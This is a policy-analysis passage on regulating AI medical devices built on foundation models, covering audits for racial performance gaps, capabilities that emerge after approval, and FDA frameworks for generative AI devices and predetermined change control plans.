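Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the foundation model and another builds a device on it. The first company doesn't know every use of its model, and the device manufacturer may be unable to inspect the training data or retrain the model. Each device needs its own audit even if the foundation model has already been tested, because Lotfinia's results suggest that racial gaps can also depend on the classifier built on the model and on the hospital.

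New abilities can also appear after approval without any change to the foundation model. A hospital that stores embeddings can train a small classifier for another disease, or for race, and run it on every past patient within minutes. A regulator can't list those abilities in advance, but it can require permission for each new output that affects care, which in effect moves the review from the model to each use of it.

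In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the approach "competency-based". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Independence matters here because a device that acts alone removes even the limited protection of a doctor's review. But neither measure covers abilities outside the device's stated task, so a device rated low-risk could still have one that nobody has examined.

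If a supplier retrains a foundation model, the scores of one racial group could shift relative to another in every device built on it, even if overall accuracy stays the same. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan could require test results for each racial group before each update. The first test would be expensive because it would need many patients, but the manufacturer could keep the labelled X-rays and run each new version on them at little extra cost.
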